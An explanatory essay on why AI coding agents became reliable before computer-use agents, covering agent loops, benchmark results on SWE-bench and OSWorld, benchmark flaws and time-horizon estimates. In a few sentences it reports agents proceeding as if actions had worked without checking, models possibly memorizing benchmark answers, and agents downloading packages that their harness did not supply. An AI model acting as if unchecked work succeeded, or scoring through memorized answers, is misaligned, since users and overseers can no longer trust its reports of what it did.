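# Why AI coding agents matured before general computer-use agents

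## Coding agents, computer-use agents and the claim about their order

An AI agent is a language model that works on a computer in steps, choosing each action based on the last result, until it finishes a task or gives up. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a software task. A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs or websites as a person would, with mouse and keyboard actions, usually working from screenshots. A computer-use agent that works only on the web is called a browser agent.

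Coding agents entered everyday professional use in 2025. Computer-use agents stayed unreliable that year, although many of the tasks people gave them, such as filling in a form or tidying a spreadsheet, look easier than repairing a large program. The reason for this order affects how one expects AI to develop. Either AI gains the ability to act autonomously in a single step, and coding happened to show it first, or it gains that ability separately in each domain.

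### The loop both kinds share

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness or scaffold, assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it responds with a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final message. The full record of observations and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

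Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes the same cycle for screen control with its Claude models. The model requests a click or a screenshot, the developer's application carries it out on a virtual machine, and the result goes back into the conversation.

The loop also has a standard formal description, the partially observable Markov decision process, which *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses for its benchmark of desktop tasks. The computer is in some state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and the transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ gives the next state. A reward function scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The process is partially observable because $o_t$ never contains everything in $s_t$. For example, a screenshot omits whatever is behind the front window, and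 the output of a command omits every file the command did not touch.

### Where the two loops differ

A coding agent receives text, mostly through a terminal (or command line), where typed commands return results as text. A computer-use agent works through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons a person sees. It usually observes the screen as a picture, which Anthropic estimates takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models process input. Harnesses often shrink the picture to fit size limits, so the toolset includes a zoom action for small print such as file names in a sidebar. Some harnesses add structured text, which may be an accessibility tree listing the elements on a screen or, on a web page, the DOM, the page's own outline of its parts.

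The actions differ just as much. A coding agent can rename a thousand files with one shell command. Anthropic's toolset for the screen has 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting, and most of the mouse actions take pixel coordinates. To press "Save", for example, a computer-use agent therefore has to locate the button on the screen, a skill that researchers call GUI grounding. A coding agent has no equivalent problem because it can name a file or a line.

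Mistakes are also easier to detect in a terminal than on a screen. A mistyped command usually returns an error message, and a failing test often names the line that failed. Engineers had to build some of this feedback, though. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, an early coding agent that they tested on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, found that the plain Linux shell gave no feedback when a model made an invalid edit. They added a linter, a program that checks code for errors, and had the harness discard any edit that broke the syntax and show the model why. A click returns much less information. In Anthropic's documentation, "OK" is a sufficient reply to one. A click on the wrong button still runs, so the agent learns of the mistake only if it looks at the next screenshot and reads it correctly. According to the same documentation, Claude sometimes proceeds as if an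 action had worked without checking.

The two kinds of agent are harder to compare on undoing errors. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Code in a private folder under Git, the standard system for recording versions of files, often meets all three. But in their small controlled tests, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out a colleague's later edits, and Git's usual way of reversing a commit failed to bring back a half-finished merge. Restoring local files also doesn't undo effects beyond the agent's own machine. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release.

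Computer-use agents run into actions they can't undo sooner than coding agents do, because so many buttons send, buy or delete. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes effects that a further action can offset, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation, from effects that nothing can remedy, such as a completed financial settlement. Benchmarks hide this difficulty. OSWorld, for example, runs in virtual machines that researchers can reset from a snapshot. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reset is often impossible on a live website or a company's own system. When the researchers deliberately put computer-use agents into an erroneous state, the agents rarely tried to get back. Explicit instructions to restore the earlier state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, which suggests that the agents had some ability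 to recover but weren't using it. The strongest commercial models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both behind the frontier by late 2026.

### One task, done both ways

In its review of OSWorld, the research institute Epoch AI quotes an instruction to "Fill all the blank cells in B1:E30" with the value in the cell above. The task begins with the sheet open in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program.

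Calc has no single command for this. According to a user forum thread, *Does Calc has such special option as there is in Excel*, one can select all the blank cells at once but cannot enter a formula into several separate selections in one motion. The usual workaround, which the tutorial *How to Fill Empty Cells with Value from Above or Below* (2023) explains, uses temporary helper columns. Adapted to this range, and assuming that columns G to J are free, it goes like this:

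1. Click G2, type `=G1` and press Enter.
2. Click G2 again. Drag the small square at its lower right corner across to J2, then drag the square of the new selection down to J30. Each helper cell now refers to the cell above it.
3. Drag from B1 to E30 and press Ctrl+C.
4. Click G1, press Ctrl+Shift+V to open the Paste Special window, tick "Skip empty cells" and confirm. The real values overwrite the formulas. Where the original was blank, the formula survives and shows the value above.
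5. Select G1 to J30, copy it, click B1, open Paste Special again and paste the values only.
6. Select G1 to J30 once more, delete it and save the file.

These steps take about twenty mouse and keyboard actions, not counting screenshots, and several can go wrong without raising an error message. If the drag in step 2 starts a few pixels away from the little square, it selects cells and fills nothing. If the tick in step 4 is missing, the blanks overwrite the formulas, and the helper block becomes a copy of the unfilled table. If a column has a blank at the top, Calc shows the reference to that empty cell as 0, and step 5 then writes the zeros into the data. In its list of limitations, Anthropic still says that complex spreadsheet operations might require multiple attempts.

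The same job in Python, with a package called openpyxl that edits spreadsheet files:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("data.xlsx")
sheet = book.active

for col in range(2, 6):        # columns B to E
    for row in range(2, 31):   # row 1 has nothing above it
        cell = sheet.cell(row, col)
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value

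left = sum(sheet.cell(r, c).value is None
           for r in range(2, 31) for c in range(2, 6))
print("blanks left:", left)
book.save("data.xlsx")
```

The loop runs from top to bottom, so it fills consecutive blanks correctly. A wrong file name stops the script with an error. The count before the last line is a small verifier, a program that checks automatically whether the work came out right. It catches a blank at the top, which the mouse route turns into zeros. A software project's test suite is a much larger verifier. Copying the file beforehand makes the edit reversible.

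The script changes the file on disk while the Calc window still holds the old version, so a later save from that window would overwrite the script's changes. Before running the script, the agent also has to find out which file is open, and it may well need to look at the screen to do so.

OSWorld scores only the final state of the machine, so an agent can complete tasks through the graphical interface or by running code. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in a further 30%. It also found models downloading spreadsheet packages when their harness had given them no tool for running code. Anthropic's quick-start example for computer use gives Claude a shell and a text editor along with the mouse. Coding agents and computer-use agents therefore overlap more than their names suggest, and a "computer use" score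 is hard to interpret without knowing which tools the harness supplied.

### What "mature" should mean

The claim that coding agents matured first is testable only if "mature" has a clear definition. An agent counts as mature here if it finishes tasks unattended at a rate its users accept, its errors are easy to detect and reverse, and people keep paying for it.

Benchmarks mainly measure unattended completion, and their results depend on the measure used. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, while a partial score averages the share of checks passed. An agent that passes nine checks out of ten on every task has a partial score of 90% and a strict completion rate of zero. Another common measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Most people would want a much higher success rate before leaving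 an agent to work alone overnight. Speed also affects whether an agent is useful. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) called the leading computer-use systems practically unusable because they took tens of minutes over tasks that people finish in a few. Those systems date from mid-2025, but Anthropic's documentation in December 2026 still lists latency as a limitation and recommends computer use for work where speed is not critical.

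The cost of errors decides what success rate is acceptable. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and saves the user $s$ minutes when it does. Checking the result costs $d$ minutes every time, since the user cannot know in advance which runs failed, and repairing a failure costs $r$. Using the agent pays when

$$p\,s > d + (1-p)\,r.$$

If a success saves ten minutes, every result takes one minute to check and a failure takes five minutes to repair, the agent is worth having above a success rate of 40%. If the repair takes two hours, because someone has to chase a wrong order by telephone, the threshold rises to about 93%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the same model, with the same skill, could be mature in one setting and useless in another, so the test partly measures the setting as well as the agent.

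Sustained paid use is the hardest test to interpret, because employers can buy a tool that staff ignore, and low introductory prices can make demand look stronger than it is. But unlike benchmarks, it shows whether people keep their subscriptions after seeing the tool fail.

### Two readings of the order

One reading treats "agents" as a level on a capability ladder, a scheme that orders AI progress in levels, and holds that a model reaches this level as a whole. Planning, keeping track of a task and recovering from surprises would then be a single general skill that applies to both code and screens. If so, a new model that is better at coding should also be better at desktop work, with little desktop-specific training. Screen agents should mostly make sensible plans but fail to carry them out, for example by misplacing clicks, and giving them text instead of pixels should close most of the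 gap with coding agents. The lag should also be short, and agents in other domains should follow quickly.

On the other reading, models become capable agents one domain at a time. The gap between coding agents and computer-use agents would then outlast general improvements in the models, and it would shrink where developers build data, practice environments and verifiers specifically for the desktop. Computer-use agents would fail at planning and procedure as well as at clicking, and training in one domain would carry over weakly to the next. Law, accounting and other fields would each have their own lag.

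The essay *Coding Agents Are Outliers* argues for the domain-by-domain view. It says that programming has immediate feedback, clear success and failure, rich tools and a vast written record of how the work is done, and that the people who build the models are programmers who use them all day. Most other professions, it argues, rely on knowledge that nobody wrote down. The essay reasons from the features of the work, without measurements, and contrasts programming with marketing, law and medicine. Filling blank cells in a spreadsheet requires no unwritten expertise, and a program can check the answer in a moment, so if agents struggled with that too, there must have been another cause.

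The bare fact that coding came first fits both readings, and so would a gap that later closed, if developers had meanwhile worked hard on both. What separates them is why the gap existed, and there are five main candidates:

- Text interface: language models handle commands and their output more easily than pixels and coordinates.
- Training data: public repositories hold enormous amounts of code and its history, while few people record and publish how they use a desktop.
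- Verifiable feedback: test suites make coding suitable for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when a verifier accepts the result.
- Hostile websites: live sites block automated visitors, change their layout and demand logins, none of which happens inside a code folder.
- Perception: seeing and pointing may simply be harder for machines than reasoning, an old idea in robotics known as Moravec's paradox.

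The interface and perception explanations are consistent with the ladder, since an agent with a general skill could still misread screens and click in the wrong place. Hostile websites are an obstacle in the agent's environment, so they provide little evidence about the skill itself. The explanations based on training data and verifiable feedback count against the ladder, because developers have to supply both again for each new kind of work, unless what a model learns from code carries over.

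## Benchmark scores from 2023 to 2026

Going by benchmark scores alone, computer-use agents reached 50% about nine months after coding agents and 80% about five months after. Both figures are less reliable than they seem, because the benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, measure success differently, and changed while scores were rising.

### How each benchmark sets and scores a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench (2023) from 2,294 real issues, such as bug reports, in twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the developers fixed it, and has to write a patch. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and are used to check that the patch doesn't break something else. The patch counts only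 if every test passes.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that software developers had checked for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The filtering alone raised scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the subset, about double its score on the full set.

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a written instruction and a command line inside a container, a sealed-off Linux environment. When the agent stops, a test script checks the container's final state. For version 2.1, the maintainers ran the listed agents themselves.

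WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of the screen benchmarks here. It has 812 tasks, written from 241 templates, and runs on private copies of typical websites. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* lists these as shops, forums, code repositories and content-management systems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes WebArena's scoring as a mix of checks on the agent's answer, the final web address and the state of the page.

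The original OSWorld has 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that depend on Google Drive. Each begins in a prepared virtual machine, often partway through a job. A script scores the final state, and might compare a saved spreadsheet with a reference copy or check that Amazon's cookies are gone. Xie and colleagues also included 30 impossible tasks, where the right response is to declare failure. Most results are pass or fail. OSWorld-Verified is the same benchmark after a large repair in July 2025, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group behind OSWorld. The lab also began running submitted agents on its own machines so that results on the official leaderboard would be comparable.

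In June, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced a successor with 108 much longer workflows. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one, compared with two minutes for a task in the original. In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, using an old-fashioned reimbursement portal, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and bank records. It also has to notice a new email that changes the task halfway through. Some tasks include a simulated user who can answer questions. Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints that score the final state, and strict completion requires passing all of them. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model judges about 11.5% of the total score.

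### The record

The table lists scores for whole-task completion only. Its OSWorld-Verified rows come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's official results. Its late 2026 scores come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark. The highest SWE-bench Verified score is a developer's own figure, taken from Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026).

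| Kind | Date | Benchmark | System | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Oct 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Coding | Spring 2024 | SWE-bench | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| Coding | Aug 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Coding | Oct 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | All Hands AI |
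| Coding | Nov 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic |
| Coding | Jun 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Digital Applied |
| Coding | Nov 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 65.8% | Snorkel AI |
| Screen | Jul 2023 | WebArena | Best GPT-4 agent | 14.41% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Screen | Apr 2024 | OSWorld | Best model tested (people: 72.36%) | 12.24% | Xie and colleagues |
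| Screen | 28 Jul 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | GTA1 with o3 | 53.1% | Yutori |
| Screen | 20 Apr 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Holo3 | 80.4% | Yutori |
| Screen | 1 Aug 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |
| Screen | Jun 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, strict | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Screen | Nov 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, strict | Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% (31.43% in another run) | Snorkel AI |

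In spring 2024, coding agents and general computer-use agents had similar benchmark scores. The 1.96% on SWE-bench in October 2023 came from models that wrote a patch in one attempt and couldn't run any code. SWE-agent, which put a model in a loop with a command line, raised the score to 12.5% that spring, while the best model on OSWorld scored 12.24%. The tasks are too different for these scores to prove that the two kinds of agent were equally good, but someone comparing the two benchmarks in mid-2024 would have had little reason to predict which score would rise first. The gap opened over the following year.

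Claude Fable 5 has the highest OSWorld-Verified score, 86.0%, of any single model that works from screenshots without a separate channel for running code. The highest score on the full leaderboard is 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that has such a channel.

### Measuring the lag

Coding agents passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of October 2024, when the start-up All Hands AI submitted its OpenHands agent. The first results above 50% on OSWorld-Verified came nine months later, on 28 July 2025, from two frameworks built around OpenAI's o3 model. The benchmark opened that day, so agents might have passed 50% a little earlier if the repaired tasks had existed. The first single model to pass 50% without a framework was ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 on 14 October 2025, nearly a year after OpenHands.

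Coding agents reached 80% on SWE-bench Verified on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Computer-use agents reached 80% on their benchmark on 20 April 2026, when Holo3, a model that the French company H Company trained specially for computer use, scored 80.4%. That score was the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so Holo3's true average may be below 80%. Two frameworks from the company Pointer were more clearly above 80% on 21 May, which makes the lag five or six months. The lag could also be counted as eleven months, because Anthropic had already reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025, a score it got by letting the model try each problem several times and picking the best attempt.

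Following one family of models avoids some of the difficulty of matching dates. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.0% on OSWorld with a generous number of steps. In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on the coding benchmark, according to Anthropic, and 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori's copy of the official results. The same two sources give 77.2% and 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored 88.6% and 83.4%, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. The gap between the coding and computer-use scores was therefore about 27, 29, 14 and then 5 points.

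The gap narrowed partly because both scores were approaching 100%, which left less room for a difference between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 1.5 times as often on desktop tasks as on coding tasks, and so did Opus 4.8. But flawed tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures, so the ratio for Opus 4.8 is less reliable.

By June 2026, the gap between coding and computer use had disappeared on some benchmarks. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, Claude Fable 5 scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% and 83.4%, while GPT-5.5 scores about five points higher on Terminal-Bench than on OSWorld-Verified. Google's models had come close too. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists that model at 78.4% on OSWorld.

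The short, shrinking lag roughly matches what the capability ladder predicts. Results from July 2025 also give the ladder some support. The model o3 completed 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified by itself and 56.0% inside a framework called Agent S2.5, in both cases without a separate channel for code. Xie and colleagues explain that such frameworks commonly use a general model to plan and a specialised model to find the right place on the screen. So o3 seems to have had the planning skill for about half of these short tasks but lacked a way to act on its plans. Frameworks can also change the prompts and how an agent tracks its progress, so the 33-point gain can't all be attributed to better pointing.

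OpenAI's next models are better evidence for the other reading. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, according to OpenAI figures reported by DevStyleR. OpenAI's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, rose only from 55.6% to 57.7% between the same two models. A general gain in the ability to act autonomously should have raised both scores substantially, so something specific to the desktop must have improved, either in the training or in the harness.

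Differences in score may well come from the harness. gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% on OSWorld-Verified after Anthropic repaired the zoom tool and raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Coding scores also vary with the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 78.2% in the benchmark's neutral one. A five-point difference between coding and computer-use scores is therefore too small to mean much.

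### Why equal percentages do not mean equal difficulty

Computer-use agents probably lagged further behind coding agents in useful work than in scores, because an agent that scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified was completing considerably bigger tasks than one that scored 80% on OSWorld-Verified. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated that about 40% of its problems would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and most of the rest up to an hour. The median OSWorld task took people about two minutes. According to Epoch AI, most OSWorld tasks can be done in fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only about 5% need more than 50. A typical task is filling the background layer of an image with green.

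The human baselines also differ. Every SWE-bench problem comes from a repair that a person completed, so in a sense people score 100%. On OSWorld, college students scored 72.36%, often using programs they didn't know. Epoch AI suspects that ambiguous wording, low motivation and broken tasks explain some of their failures. XLANG Lab has since repaired the tasks but still uses the original study's 72% as its human reference, so developers who now report results "above human level" on OSWorld are comparing them with students' scores on an older version. The first entry to exceed that reference on the official board, on 11 December 2025, made ten attempts at each task.

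Scores on two benchmarks for the same kind of agent can differ by more than scores on coding and screen benchmarks do. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified but only 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, according to gentic.news. Anyone who used the SWE-bench Pro score to measure coding ability would conclude that this model was better at operating a desktop than at programming.

Part of the rise on OSWorld from 12.24% to 86.0% also comes from giving agents more steps. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, while the 86.0% result from August 2026 used a limit of 100. On the repaired benchmark, o3 scored 9.1% with 15 steps and 23.0% with 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 and 62.9% with 100. The longer limit is arguably fairer, because a short one fails agents that could have finished the task with more steps.

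Length has a large effect on strict scores even if the individual steps get no harder. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $q$, independently, and any wrong step ruins the task. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$P = q^{\,n}.$$

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports a score of 83.5% for Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, where a run averages about 30 steps. That corresponds to $q \approx 0.994$. For its longer workflows, the paper gives an average of more than 250 steps in one place and 318 tool calls for Opus 4.7 in another. The formula predicts strict completion rates of about 22% and 15% at these lengths. The actual rate was 20.6%.

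Assuming a constant error rate per step is crude, because agents can correct mistakes, some steps matter far more than others, and OSWorld 2.0 adds difficulties that the old tasks lacked, such as information that the agent has to infer. Still, much of the fall in scores from 83.5% to 20.6% could come from the same small error rate acting over ten times as many steps. The same reasoning applies to coding, but there test results give an agent more chances to catch a mistake before it affects the final result.

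### Errors in the tests

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and found serious errors in about 10%. In one, the reference answer to a calculation was wrong. In another, the user complained that the spreadsheet cells were too big, and the checker accepted any lower zoom level, including a useless 10%. Other instructions were valid but easy to misread. One told the agent to align a text box to the right without specifying whether to move the box or the words inside it. Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether this ambiguity was fair.

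Repairs to the benchmark also make scores from different dates harder to compare. The July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and checkers, according to Epoch, and another 10% of the instructions have changed since. A team of about ten at XLANG Lab fixed about 300 reported problems over two months. Some websites had begun to block automated visitors or had changed their layout. Some checkers rejected correct answers, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the reference but gave the same result. Fixing these faults raises the scores of agents that haven't improved. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change between runs.

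Checkers still make mistakes after the repairs. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, using two language models as judges and people to settle disagreements. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, including 10 of 57 for OSWorld-Verified and 5 of 23 for WebArena. In the OSWorld-Verified cases, the checker had rejected eight valid solutions and two attempts at a task that was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery to report on. The samples are small, and the reviewers looked only at failures, so they couldn't measure how often checkers pass bad work. As agents improve, their genuine failures should disappear while the faulty tasks remain, so a growing share of the recorded failures would be wrong.

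SWE-bench Verified has more serious flaws. OpenAI, which created it, said in a February 2026 audit that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. If models could not pass those tests without having seen the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, yet Claude Fable 5 has 95.0%. Some correct patches presumably pass because they happen to match what the tests expect. Models may also have memorized answers, since OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

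This casts particular doubt on the date when coding agents passed 80%, because 80.9% is close to the level where the flawed tests begin to matter. If memorization helped Claude Opus 4.5 pass 80%, coding agents reached that standard later, and computer-use agents were less than five months behind. Independent checking is also less common for coding results. In June 2026, Digital Applied counted 99 self-reported results among 100 SWE-bench Verified entries, whereas XLANG Lab itself runs the entries on its official computer-use leaderboard.

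### Reading the newest scores

OSWorld 2.0 results were already difficult to compare in November 2026, five months after the benchmark's release. Snorkel AI lists two strict completion scores for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 44.33% and 31.43%. A copy of Anthropic's table at Tabbit lists 39.6% for Opus 5 and 41.7% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Meta reported 32.0% for its Muse Spark 1.3, while Snorkel AI lists 39.25%.

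Steel.dev, which tracks these results, warns that the June and August 2026 releases differ in both tasks and grading, and that Anthropic changed both again for its Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel's two figures may well differ because they come from different releases. The lowest result for Opus 5 is the safest to use, and it is still eleven points above the best result at launch. The claim that strict completion more than doubled in five months depends on the highest Opus 5 result.

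Several developers prefer to publish partial scores, which need a separate comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports partial scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Elsewhere, Opus 5's partial score ranges from 68.3% to 77.7%, so the order of the top models could easily change with the release or the grader. OpenAI's timing estimates are more relevant to maturity. Based on a simulation of delays, OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. At that pace, a computer-use agent is no longer slower than its users, at least on long jobs.

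Newer coding benchmarks are also hard, so low strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 do not on their own show that computer use is still well behind coding. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 as the leader on Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 42.7%, which is within the range of its strict scores on OSWorld 2.0. The best agent on SWE-bench CLI, which requires validated changes across several files, completes 16.6% of tasks. On Senior SWE-bench, a test of senior-level engineering, the leader solves 39.3%. People who design a new benchmark generally choose tasks that current agents fail, so a low first score reflects that choice as much as the agents' ability. New computer-use benchmarks also keep appearing. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes one from late November that covers phones, Windows and macOS as well as the Ubuntu desktops of OSWorld. Agents remain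 significantly behind people on its long tasks.

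## How long a task each kind of agent can finish

SWE-bench Verified has much bigger tasks than OSWorld, so a fair comparison needs a scale that accounts for task size, such as the time people need to finish each task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit, timed skilled people on software and research tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

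METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the main attempt to put coding agents and computer-use agents on this scale. It uses public benchmark scores, including those from OSWorld and WebArena. It estimates horizons of around 100 minutes for software in early 2025 and one or two minutes for computer use.

### Turning a score into a task length

METR models success with a logistic curve:

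$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an agent completes a task, $t$ is the time a person needs for it, and $h$ is the agent's horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the right side is zero, so $p$ is 50%. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 1.8 when $\beta$ is 0.6. If most models on a benchmark had a slope below 0.25, METR considered the link between length and difficulty too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

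Estimating both $h$ and $\beta$ requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of tasks with different lengths. For OSWorld, METR had only one overall score per agent, so it assumed that $\beta$ was about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon $h$ that would reproduce each agent's score.

Suppose that every task takes a person 2 minutes and an agent completes 40% of them. Then

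$$h = 2 \times 2^{\ln(0.4/0.6)/0.6} \approx 2 \times 2^{-0.68} \approx 1.25 \text{ minutes}.$$

These inputs are close to the real ones. In spring 2025, Epoch AI reported a median human time of about 112 seconds on OSWorld and a score of 42.5% for the best agent. METR's actual calculation used a range of task lengths and divided the human times by 0.7236, the share of OSWorld tasks that people completed, because a task that people often fail is harder than its length suggests. That correction would raise the 1.25 minutes to about 1.7.

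The assumed slope has little effect in this example because 40% is close to 50%. A $\beta$ of 0.3 would give a horizon of 0.8 minutes, and a $\beta$ of 1 would give 1.5.

On the same curve, with $\beta$ at 0.6, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. That is 15 seconds for the agent in the example. An agent with a 100-minute horizon would reach 80% on tasks of about 20 minutes, which are long enough to be worth delegating.

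### A gap of about two years

METR found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The estimate of this gap is rough. METR puts it at about 50 times in the results and about 100 times for OSWorld in the conclusion.

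METR put computer use about two years behind software. A 50-fold gap in time horizon is $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each. Gaps of 40-fold and 100-fold give 21 and 27 months. The lag depends more on the doubling time than on the size of the gap. Software horizons had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, which would make the lag more than three years. In January 2026, METR revised its software tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. That estimate covers most of the relevant period and gives a lag of about 24 months.

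The revised estimates also allow a check that doesn't depend on a growth rate. They put GPT-4's software horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. If computer-use agents had a horizon of one or two minutes in spring 2025, they still hadn't matched GPT-4's central estimate two years after its release in March 2023.

The lag between the two benchmarks' 50% scores was only nine months, compared with METR's two years. Most of the difference comes from task size. A typical SWE-bench Verified problem takes an engineer perhaps 20 minutes, ten times as long as a typical OSWorld task. A tenfold increase in task length is 3.3 doublings, which take about 13 months at four months each. Adding the nine-month lag gives 22 months, close to METR's figure. The match is partly luck, because the 20 minutes is a rough reading of developers' estimates.

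The similar growth rates give the capability ladder some support, because one would expect them if general improvements in the models helped both kinds of agent. But a model that can handle 100-minute programming tasks and only two-minute desktop tasks has not reached the level of "agent" as a whole, unless something about working through a screen keeps it from showing its skill. Progress also varied widely across the other domains. Horizons for mathematics contests doubled about every three months, while those for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months.

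METR suggested poor tooling as one possible cause of the short horizons on OSWorld, where misplaced clicks were common. WebArena gives agents the structure of a page as text, so they do not have to work out everything from a picture, but horizons there were still roughly 50 times shorter than in other domains. METR acknowledged that click errors might not explain this gap. The result counts against the idea that agents have a general skill and are held back only by difficulty reading the screen. Other features of the interface could still matter, because an agent that reads a page as text still has to work through its menus and forms one action at a time.

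### How far to trust the estimate

When METR tested its shortcut on its own software tasks, horizons based on overall scores alone were within a factor of two of the full method's results, and usually within 25%. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. There it exaggerated the growth in horizons because it overestimated the length of problems that high-scoring models could handle. Nobody had measured the slope for OSWorld, so the same error could have affected the computer-use trend.

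METR also acknowledges that it had too few benchmarks with short horizons to say whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. It adds that many of its estimates fall outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes another way to estimate human task times, criticises the approach for relying on "benchmark-specific heuristics and strong priors about task structure".

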